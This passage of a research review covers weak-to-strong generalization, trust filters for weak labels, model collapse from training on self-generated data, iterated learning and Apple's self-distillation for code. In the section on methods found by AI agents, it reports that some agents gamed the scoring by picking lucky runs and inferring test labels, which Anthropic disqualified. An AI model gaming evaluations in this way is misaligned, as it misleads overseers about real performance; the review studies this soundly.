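The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at this scale. EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as discarding labels that conflicted with the student's activations and training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, but none consistently helped.

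EleutherAI's Bayesian explanation is that the labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. As in the earlier discussion of honesty and imitation, enough predictable mistakes outweigh any fixed prior. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites evidence from language models that too many teacher-labelled examples eventually erase the student's advantage.

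### Choosing which weak labels to trust

A student can do much better if it trains only on the labels its teacher probably got right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was right. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the network on one dataset with true labels, then used it to rate the teacher's answers on five others. For chess, they trained it on a separate set of puzzles. The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher.

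| Model | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% |
| Student trained on unfiltered weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student trained on the most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

Beating the teacher can be easy, as the general-knowledge results show. Before any training, the student had already covered 78% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the same student trained on true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery relative to the untrained student rather than the teacher. By that measure, training on the unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement for this student, but only 12% for OLMo2 13B, a student from another model family. Filtering the labels raised OLMo2's recovery to 96%.

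In chess, 95% of the moves the filter selected were correct, although the teacher solved only 7% of the test puzzles. More surprisingly, the student trained on these moves beat the one trained on true labels. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the chosen puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, only half a point lower. That half point may reflect positions in which Stockfish rated the teacher's move above the official one. Using each student as the teacher of the next larger one raised the final score to 48.2%.

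Results with the OLMo2 models show that filtering has limits. In chess, the 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% when trained on trusted labels, compared with 54.5% when trained on true ones. The method also needs some true labels from a related dataset in addition to the weak labels.

### Methods found by AI agents

AI agents produced another of the strongest results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to train a 4-billion-parameter student from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. The student learned to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, a task close to the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

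Several of the agents' methods combined the weak labels with the student's own predictions. One of these recovered 78% of the gap. In outline, it prompted the untrained student to choose the better of two answers, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimated the teacher's error rate on different kinds of example, and used Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's prediction into a new soft label. Where the teacher seemed unreliable, the new label relied mostly on the student's prediction. After training on these labels, the student produced better predictions, which the method used in another round.

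Some methods transferred better than others. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, but it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough.

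The 97% also depended partly on true labels. The agents could not see the labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used the scores to select lucky training runs or to work out the labels of individual test examples. Anthropic detected and disqualified these tricks, but even legitimate use of the scores let the agents choose the methods whose predictions best matched the true labels. People who supervise a model on questions they cannot answer would not have these scores.

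### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Averaging removes errors without adding anything that was missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues write that their chess results are not evidence that a low temperature produces new kinds of reasoning, or solutions that no human expert could devise. Their theory also assumes that the model is used in the same kinds of situation as those it was trained on. Abreu and colleagues caution that their experiments are artificial, and their three routes do not include the discovery of a wholly new skill.

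Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may make weak supervision look easier than it will be. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting human mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small models. A student trained on human labels could therefore more easily learn to report what people believe, as the human simulator does.

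Their students had probably also seen many of the tasks in pretraining, since the web is full of science questions with answers. Superhuman abilities would not appear in pretraining data in the same way, and might be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for a newer student model that had been trained only on unlabeled images. The student became significantly more accurate than AlexNet.

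Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept rather than methods developers should use. They checked their student models against true labels many times while designing the methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until later. EleutherAI conclude that a student that seems to outperform its teacher still has to be tested against more reliable labels than those it was trained on.

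## The view that training on its own outputs degrades a model

A model that trains on its own outputs gets no new information from them, whereas a student can learn from a weak teacher because the teacher's labels contain some information the student lacks. The model's errors can build up if each round's outputs become the next round's training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls the result model collapse. In the early stage, the model loses rare outputs, and in the late stage it produces a narrow range of outputs that barely resemble the original data.

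Xie and Hu (2026) state a strong form of this view in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, writing that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and that recovery is nearly impossible. Whether this is right depends on how the model's outputs are sampled and what happens to the older data.

### The expected gradient is zero

Let q(y) be the probability that a model gives to output y, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training on one sampled output follows the gradient of −log q(y). If the samples come from the model itself, the average gradient is

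−Σ q(y) ∇ log q(y)

= −Σ ∇q(y)

= −∇ Σ q(y) = −∇1 = 0

The second line holds because the gradient of log q is q's gradient divided by q. The third holds because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters.

Suppose a model gives a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "fox", then trains on a label sampled from those probabilities. The gradient on the "dog" logit is −0.3 if the label is "dog" and 0.7 otherwise, so the average gradient is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. This average is zero even if the animal is actually a wolf, so on average training neither corrects the model's mistake nor makes it worse.

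*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result holds for exact sampling and the likelihood of the complete sequence, and that biased decoding, weighting answers by length or filtering them can each break it. Developers deliberately break it when they keep only the outputs that pass a check.

Sampling at a temperature other than 1 is biased and can change a model quickly, even without sampling error. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) includes temperature in its equations for the loop, so the expected next sample follows the model's temperature-adjusted distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "dog" rises from 70% to 91%, and a model trained on unlimited samples learns exactly that probability. A second round at the same temperature raises it to 99.3%. Temperatures above 1 instead move the model towards giving every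 answer the same probability.

### How sampling error accumulates

When a model trains on its own samples drawn at temperature 1, it changes only because the dataset is finite. If it fits the samples perfectly, it learns their frequencies, which differ slightly from the probabilities that produced them. Later rounds do not correct the difference, because their targets come from the changed model, where the expected gradient is again zero.

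Suppose a model describes the ages of buildings with a bell curve of variance σ². In each round it draws n ages from the curve, and maximum likelihood fits a new curve to those ages alone. The new variance is the sample's average squared distance from its own mean. Measured from the old mean, that average would be σ² in expectation. The sample's own mean fits the sample better, which lowers the figure by σ²/n:

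expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

After t rounds, the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With 100 samples a round, it halves in about 69 rounds, and with 10,000 it takes about 6,900. A few runs that stay wide raise the average, so a typical run narrows faster, halving its variance in about 34 rounds with 100 samples.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero with probability 1. The random changes multiply, so a variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower. The average across runs stays constant only because a shrinking share of runs have increasingly large variances. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that collapse in the same loop is almost certain unless the dataset grows fast enough or keeps its older data.

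The mean of the curve also moves. Under maximum likelihood, the shifts add up to a typical distance of one original standard deviation. The collapsed model therefore produces a single age, about as far from the original mean as one random draw from the original curve would be.

The loss of rare outcomes is easier to see with separate categories. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A model that matches such a sample gives the outcome a probability of zero, so it can never appear again. The outcome has disappeared in 53% of runs by the second round and in more than 80% by the tenth. Its average probability across all runs is still 1%, because it has become more common in the runs where it survives.

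A larger sample is less likely to miss this outcome, but it can still miss rarer ones. In 10,000 samples, an outcome with a probability of 1% is almost certain to appear, but one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing 37% of the time. Early collapse therefore affects outcomes that are rare relative to the size of the dataset.

In the late stage, only one answer is left. The model ends up always labelling the blurred photograph "dog" in 70% of runs, "wolf" in 20% and "fox" in 10%, because each answer's chance of taking over equals its starting probability. Before that, diversity falls at the same rate as the bell curve's variance. Two answers drawn from the starting model differ with probability 46%, and each round multiplies this probability by 1 − 1/n on average.

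Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, extend the argument to exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes both examples. Maximum likelihood leaves the expected value of the model's summary statistics unchanged from one round to the next. Their actual values fluctuate until they reach a state in which the model's outputs no longer vary, and then stay there. Jangjoo and colleagues also find that a prior, or a single outside data point in each round, can be enough to prevent this.

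These results support Xie and Hu's claim that degradation is inevitable in a loop that replaces all its data with a fixed number of new samples, though it could take a very long time with a large dataset. Their claim about recovery is harder to defend. The loop cannot bring back a lost outcome on its own, but one real example of that outcome would give the model an infinite loss, and training would restore it. A neural network's softmax also never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so even without outside data, a rare output can fade without disappearing for good.

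### The experiment with a language model

Real networks add other errors to those of finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues name three sources:

- *Finite samples* can miss rare outcomes, as in the examples above. This error disappears as the number of samples grows.
- *Limited models* cannot represent every distribution. A single bell curve fitted to the two groups of building-age estimates puts probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error occurs only in the first round, since the next curve can match the first one exactly.
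- *Imperfect training* can leave a model away from the best fit even with unlimited data and a model that could represent it. Gradient descent may, for example, favour some solutions over others in every round.

To test the effect on text, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large a dataset as the original. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

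Fine-tuning on the real Wikipedia articles had lowered the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The later models were much worse than the first, but still predicted Wikipedia better than the model before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

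Later models wrote more passages that were very likely under the first model, which fits the loss of rare outputs, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with other churches, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help. It led to less suitable continuations and doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment.

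The models generated their text with beam search rather than plain sampling. The search kept the five most promising continuations at each step, which favours probable text, so each generation would have learned a narrower distribution than the one before even with unlimited data. The results show that repeated training on such text damages a small model within a few rounds, but not how much of the damage came from finite samples.

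Chatbots' answers can become less varied without any retraining when their outputs are fed back to them as sources. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had chatbots answer questions from web pages and gradually added articles based on the chatbots' own answers. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers became essentially identical.

### Iterated learning

Unlike random drift, a learner's own preferences can favour one outcome over another of the same frequency. By the early 2000s, researchers were studying how these preferences shape human languages. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from another's speech, then speaks to the next learner, and so on down a chain. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out which languages such a chain produces in the long run.

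Each of their learners has the same prior, P(h), which gives the probability of each possible language before hearing any speech. A language with a high prior needs little evidence to be learned. The learner hears some data d, uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each language given d, and samples a language from those probabilities. Now suppose the previous speaker's language follows the prior. The speech then has probability P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h), and the next learner's language has probability

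Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data sum to 1. So once the chain follows the prior, it keeps following it. The chain also converges to the prior from any starting point, provided that it can get from any language to any other.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that use one word for different sets of objects. Suppose the languages agree on half of the objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and each learner hears about just one object. If the prior gives the first language 60%, the chance that a learner speaks it changes as follows:

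| Learner | If the first learner speaks language 1 | If the first learner speaks language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 76% | 36% |
| 3 | 66% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 61% | 58% |

After five learners, the language the chain started with hardly matters. More data per learner slows the process but doesn't change the end point. A single chain keeps switching between languages rather than settling on one, and over many learners it spends 60% of the time on the first language.

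If learners always pick the most probable language instead of sampling one, the first language's share rises to about 95% with the same numbers. The share would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, because a slight preference decides every case in which the evidence is neutral. Picking the most probable language therefore turns a weak bias into a strong one. This may be closer to how networks learn, since Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

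Both results assume that each learner hears only one speaker. Later mathematical work found that when learners hear several speakers, the outcome depends on more than the prior.

### The 2026 test on two language models

In the experiment in *Iterated Learning* (2007), chains of people learned a relationship between two quantities from the answers of earlier participants, and the chains converged on what learners find natural. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that this took one to four generations and that the chains ended with rising straight lines whatever relationship they started from.

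Guo and colleagues then looked for the same effect in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The model in each generation generated 50,000 continuations of short prompts, which were the next model's only training data. Each new model started from the original pretrained model, not from its predecessor, so every model had the same prior and only the data passed from one generation to the next. The experiment ran for ten generations, with five repetitions of each condition.

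The LLaMA models lost rare constructions first. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 types of sentence construction into four groups by frequency and measured how varied each group's use remained. By the tenth generation, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common kept 88%. Constructions that depend on conversational context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns.

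Grammar also became more regular, as we would expect from a bias towards simple rules. The measured regularity of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, with similar changes in German (0.48 to 0.70) and Turkish (0.71 to 0.91). By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", but the much more common "went" was still in use in the last generation.

Compositionality, here the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a chain that began with artificial, perfectly regular text, it also rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, which suggests that the early rise is not just the result of cleaning up irregular human text. Guo and colleagues argue that retraining first favours structure that is easy to learn, then destroys it because nothing requires the text to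 communicate. Selecting passages by how well they conveyed information kept compositionality at 0.48, while discarding the same share at random left it at 0.33.

Two very different starting texts led to nearly the same value, as the theory predicts. But compositionality was still falling between the seventh and tenth generations, so the experiment doesn't show that the chains had reached an equilibrium, let alone that the equilibrium was the models' prior. The prediction of a rise and fall comes from later research on the pressure to communicate, not from the proof by Griffiths and Kalish. Guo and colleagues describe the link between their models and Bayesian learners as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

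The sampling method also complicates the result. The standard setting was a temperature of 0.8 with a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens, roughly the last 5% of the probability. Both choices directly reduce rare outputs, whatever the model's bias. Compositionality peaked in the second generation at a temperature of 0.5 and in the fourth at a temperature of 1, so sampling affected the speed of the process. The fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, is also open to another reading. Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign that vocabulary narrowed, but a lower exponent by itself means that word frequencies have become more even.

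### Scheduled sampling

A model's own outputs can also change what it learns when they appear in the input and the targets are real. In 2015, researchers introduced scheduled sampling to prepare language models for continuing their own text, which is also the problem that on-policy distillation addresses. During training, scheduled sampling replaces some words in a real sentence with words sampled from the model, which must still predict the next word of the original sentence. The share of sampled words starts at zero and gradually increases.

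Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that replacing words in the training text with the model's own samples changes which distribution has the lowest loss. Suppose half of all texts are "good morning" and half are "happy birthday". If the model's sample "happy" replaces "good", the target is still "morning". When every first word is a sample, the first word is unrelated to the target, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "morning" and "birthday" 50% each after either word. When half of the first words are samples, the loss is lowest when the model gives "birthday" 75% and "morning" 25% after "happy". A perfectly trained model therefore writes "happy morning" in a quarter of the texts that start with "happy".

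In scheduled sampling, as the share of sampled words approaches 100%, the model with the lowest training loss ignores the preceding text and predicts each word from its position alone. More data or a larger model would only bring training closer to this result. On-policy distillation avoids the problem because the teacher supplies a target for the text the student wrote, whereas scheduled sampling keeps the target from the original training sentence.

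Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár suspected that the researchers had stopped training before it converged, and that stopping early happened to produce a better model than ordinary maximum likelihood.

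## The view that training on its own outputs can hold steady or help

A model collapses most reliably when its own samples replace all of its earlier training data. Developers usually keep the earlier data, and when they generate text for training, they usually adjust the temperature and leave out unlikely tokens. Both practices change what training converges to. Keeping the earlier data can stop errors from building up, and changing how text is sampled gives the model a target that differs from its current predictions. In one experiment, training on such a target made a language model much better at programming.

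### Replacing the data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) works out how keeping old data affects linear regression. The first model is a linear fit to noisy measurements. Its predictions for the original inputs, plus fresh random noise, become the next model's labels.

Suppose each model sees only the latest labels. It inherits its predecessor's error and adds an independent one of the same average size, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times its first value. Now suppose each model trains on the original measurements and every later batch of labels. The batch for round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After n rounds the total is

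first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first error.

Later models in the accumulating loop also train on more data, but this explains only part of the difference. If each model trains only on new labels, but on as many as the accumulated dataset would hold, the terms shrink as 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum grows without limit. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

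| Round | New labels only, fixed number | New labels only, growing number | All labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't make the synthetic labels useful. A model trained on the original measurements alone would have an error of 1 in every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise warns that accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. The result matters most for web data, where developers often can't tell which text a model wrote.

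Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories. In each round, they trained a newly initialised model on the current dataset and used it to generate as many stories as the original dataset contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose from round to round, faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. By the eighth round of replacement, one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Accumulating synthetic stories without keeping the originals slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it, as in the regression.

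Accumulation also kept the loss roughly constant over eight rounds for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. But the error of an image generator trained on photographs of faces still rose slowly, and its faces lost details such as glasses. An earlier study by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, which used a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, had found fast deterioration despite accumulation.

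### When accumulation is enough

In the regression, each model only relabels the same inputs, whereas a language model generates whole new examples. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) analyses maximum likelihood training on whole generated examples. Each round adds n samples from the latest model to all the earlier data, and the next model is fitted to the whole collection. After T rounds, only 1/T of the data are real.

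They prove that the latest model's parameters nevertheless stay close to the true ones, with high probability. The error is of order 1/√n, however many rounds have passed, and the forward KL from the true distribution is of order 1/n. The proof needs several conditions:

- The true distribution is one that the model can represent.
- All the distributions that the model can represent give a positive probability to the same set of outcomes.
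- Near the true parameters, the log-probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change.
- Near the true parameters, every small change to the parameters changes the distribution.
- The number of samples per round grows at least as fast as a certain power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The proof uses the fact that a model's expected gradient on its own samples is zero, so each new batch moves the parameters in a random direction. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes training on fresh samples alone as a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value. The random steps in that process need not shrink, so they can move the model far from where it started. With accumulation, the step in round t is about 1/t as large, because the new batch is averaged with all the earlier ones. The squared step sizes again sum to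 at most π²/6 times the first.

Without the smoothness condition, collapse can happen immediately. Barzilai and Shamir construct an example in which the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also put a small probability, α/2, on the region between 2 and 3, half of it in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as α grows. The first model is nearly perfect, but its largest training value is slightly below 1, so the best fit has α at about 1/(2n). The next n samples then have roughly a one-in-five chance of including at least one between 2 and 3. If they do, the second model can greatly raise its likelihood by increasing α and placing the spike on that point, so it ends up far from the truth even though half of its data are real.

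This construction depends on the sample size n. Another works for every n, and its number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly as log log n. In both constructions, maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution given enough real data.

Barzilai and Shamir consider their examples artificial and think most neural networks at least approximately meet the conditions. A softmax does give every token a positive probability. But a large network's weights can usually be changed in some ways without changing any prediction, which violates the fourth condition, and no language model can represent the true distribution of text exactly. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that accumulation can work than that it must work.

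### When a model's outputs return as examples

On the web, other people decide which of a model's outputs return as training data. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) models the worst case as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language (a set of valid strings) from a known collection. It reveals valid strings one at a time, and the generator must eventually produce only valid strings that have not yet appeared. In the replay version, the opponent can also show the generator its own past outputs, including invalid ones.

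Whether replay does harm depends on what the generator has to achieve. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, the same number is enough with replay. The generator ignores examples that match its past outputs, and early on it restricts what it produces so that the opponent has little to replay. If the number of examples needed can differ between languages, replay can make the task impossible. If the generator only has to succeed eventually, it can still do so for any countable collection of languages, but not for every uncountable one.

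Replay is most damaging when the generator must name a whole language whose strings are all valid. The opponent can then show it any string from any language it has named, much as users can publish anything a released model writes. In this version, generation can become impossible even for a finite collection of languages.

The game involves no probabilities and no loss, so it doesn't predict how cross-entropy training behaves. It supports the common practice of marking a model's outputs and removing them from later training data, but it also shows that this can't always succeed.

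Many models also train on one another's outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that whether they collapse depends on where the data originally came from. A model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source of its own. But a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that generated the data learned from stable sources.

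### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern the loss on real data, which rises catastrophically, by any amount, or without limit. Four concern the outputs, which lose all variety, merge or omit common types, lose rare cases, or include things absent from the real data. The last is a change in how much additional data helps.

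Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In a 2023 experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so they read the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

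Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar confusion in the bell-curve example. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks while the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean wanders, though it is natural to assume that the shrinking variance is the cause. When the variance is estimated by dividing by n − 1, the mean's expected squared shift grows by σ²/n in every round.

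They also argue that complete collapse is too slow to matter. If a model exactly learns the frequencies in its latest samples, the expected number of rounds until one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution. They conclude that with a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing a problem.

This estimate covers only the final stage of collapse, and only with undistorted sampling. Outcomes that are rare for the size of the dataset can still disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare data, and consider this a more serious threat than a general breakdown. They don't expect loss to rise catastrophically or without limit as long as real data remain in the pool. They are less certain about a loop in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains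 on only a sample of it. The loss seems to stabilise in that case, but nobody had proved this when they wrote.

### How temperature and cut-offs change the target

The theorems about accumulation assume that models train on faithful samples of their own distribution. If a model with distribution p generates its training data at temperature T, the target distribution becomes

p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

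where the sum runs over all possible outputs z. The power comes from the softmax, since dividing a logit by T before taking its exponential is the same as raising the exponential to the power 1/T. If T is 1, the target equals the model's current distribution, which is why the expected gradient is then zero. If the model fits its target exactly and repeats the process k times, the power becomes 1/T^k.

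A cut-off changes the target by removing the less likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the model gives the blurred photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "fox". A top-p of 0.8 keeps only "dog" and "wolf", so the target is 0.78, 0.22 and 0. The gradients on the three logits are −0.08, −0.02 and 0.10, so training lowers the "fox" logit. It keeps lowering it for as long as it runs, because a softmax never reaches zero.

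Combining a high temperature with a cut-off removes some answers and evens out the rest. At a temperature of 1.6, the three probabilities become 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. A top-p of 0.8 then removes "fox", leaving 0.69 for "dog" and 0.31 for "wolf". Neither step uses any information about the animal, so if it is a fox, the model learns to rule out the right answer. These steps help only if the unlikely answers are mostly wrong.

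### Apple's simple self-distillation

In computer code, they often are. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, reported in April 2026 that models can become better programmers by training on their own unchecked answers. The researchers, who work at Apple, used this procedure:

1. Take about 10,000 competitive-programming problems, without their solutions.
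2. Have the model write one answer to each. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the temperature was 1.6, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8.
3. Discard only empty answers and single-line stubs. Nobody runs the code or checks whether it is correct.
4. Fine-tune the same model on the answers with ordinary cross-entropy.

They tested the models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved in at least one of five attempts.

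| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

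Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most. Its improvement was largest on hard problems, where its success rate rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. On an older set of 374 problems, its overall rate rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. The smallest gains in the table are less certain, since a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points on 131 problems is only about three or four problems.

Changing the original model's temperature improved its results much less than training did. At the temperatures Zhang and colleagues tried, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved between 41.3% and 43.5% of the problems. The trained model scored 11.8 percentage points higher than the original did at its best temperature.

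Training on programming sometimes damaged other skills. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands, and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Llama's AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number. The 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about 2 points of their earlier scores on most tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge.

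### Precision in some places, variety in others

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one continuation makes sense, such as the value that must follow "if n ==", but many wrong tokens still have a little probability. At a "fork", several continuations could work, such as starting a function with a loop or with a recursive call. Lowering the temperature reduces both mistakes at locks and variety at forks, and raising it increases both.

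At a lock, one or two tokens survive the cut-off, and training moves the probability of all the others onto them. At a fork, several tokens survive, and a training temperature above 1 makes their probabilities more equal. The trained model can then use a higher temperature at forks with less risk at locks.

In a simulation that illustrates this, every successful path includes one fork and three locks. The original model gives the right token at each lock a probability of 75%, so sampling at temperature 1 gets all three right 42% of the time. Training raises these probabilities to 94.8% and 85%. When each model is sampled at its own best temperature, training raises the chance of completing a whole path from 8.3% to 13.8%. The best temperature rises from 0.64 to 2.09.

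Measurements of Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the model put more probability on the top few tokens, but when the temperature was raised, it had more options than the original model. In a separate set of shorter training runs, the best result with a cut-off during data generation was 49.7%, higher than any result without one. Without a cut-off, performance depended mostly on the product of the training and test temperatures, as the formula for the target predicts. Performance was best when this product was about 1.2.

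The gains don't seem to require correct training answers. In one test, the researchers generated the data at a temperature of 2 with no cut-off. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish in several languages. A model trained on this data still solved 48.1% of the problems, as long as it used a cut-off when answering.

The theory does not easily explain this last result. If a model exactly fits data generated without a cut-off, training only raises its temperature, and the original model never scored above 43.5% at any temperature tested. Even with a cut-off, applying the training settings and then the test settings to the original model's probabilities would reproduce an exact fit without any training. Zhang and colleagues compared their models only with methods that apply one temperature and one set of cut-offs. Some of the gain may therefore come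 from training having the same effect as two-stage sampling, which nobody tried, and some from the ways real training falls short of an exact fit.

One such difference is that the instruct models trained on the same data repeatedly. They trained for 2,500 steps with 32 sequences per step, or about eight passes through the data if each sequence holds one answer. Each pass pulls the model towards the particular answers it sampled, an effect the theory leaves out.

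### A conflicting result and further rounds

Training a model on its own unchecked answers does not always help. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to programming questions, and it did worse than before on both versions of LiveCodeBench that Apple used. It improved when they trained it only on answers that passed its own checks.

Their experiment wasn't an exact replication. They generated answers at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, whereas Apple used 1.6 and 0.8 for its version of the 4-billion-parameter model. A temperature below 1 makes a model less varied at forks, which could explain the decline. But Apple's Llama model improved by 3.5 points after training on answers generated at the same temperature of 0.8 and a stricter top-p of 0.8. The models and the questions differed too, so it is unclear which difference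 mattered.

Apple's gains came from a single round, and small distortions can grow when the process repeats. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) followed a language model through several rounds of training on its own answers, with one answer per prompt, two passes through the data and a top-p cut-off of 0.95. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's predictions on those answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Most of the fall came from training twice on the same single answer to each prompt, and the rest came from the top-p cut-off.

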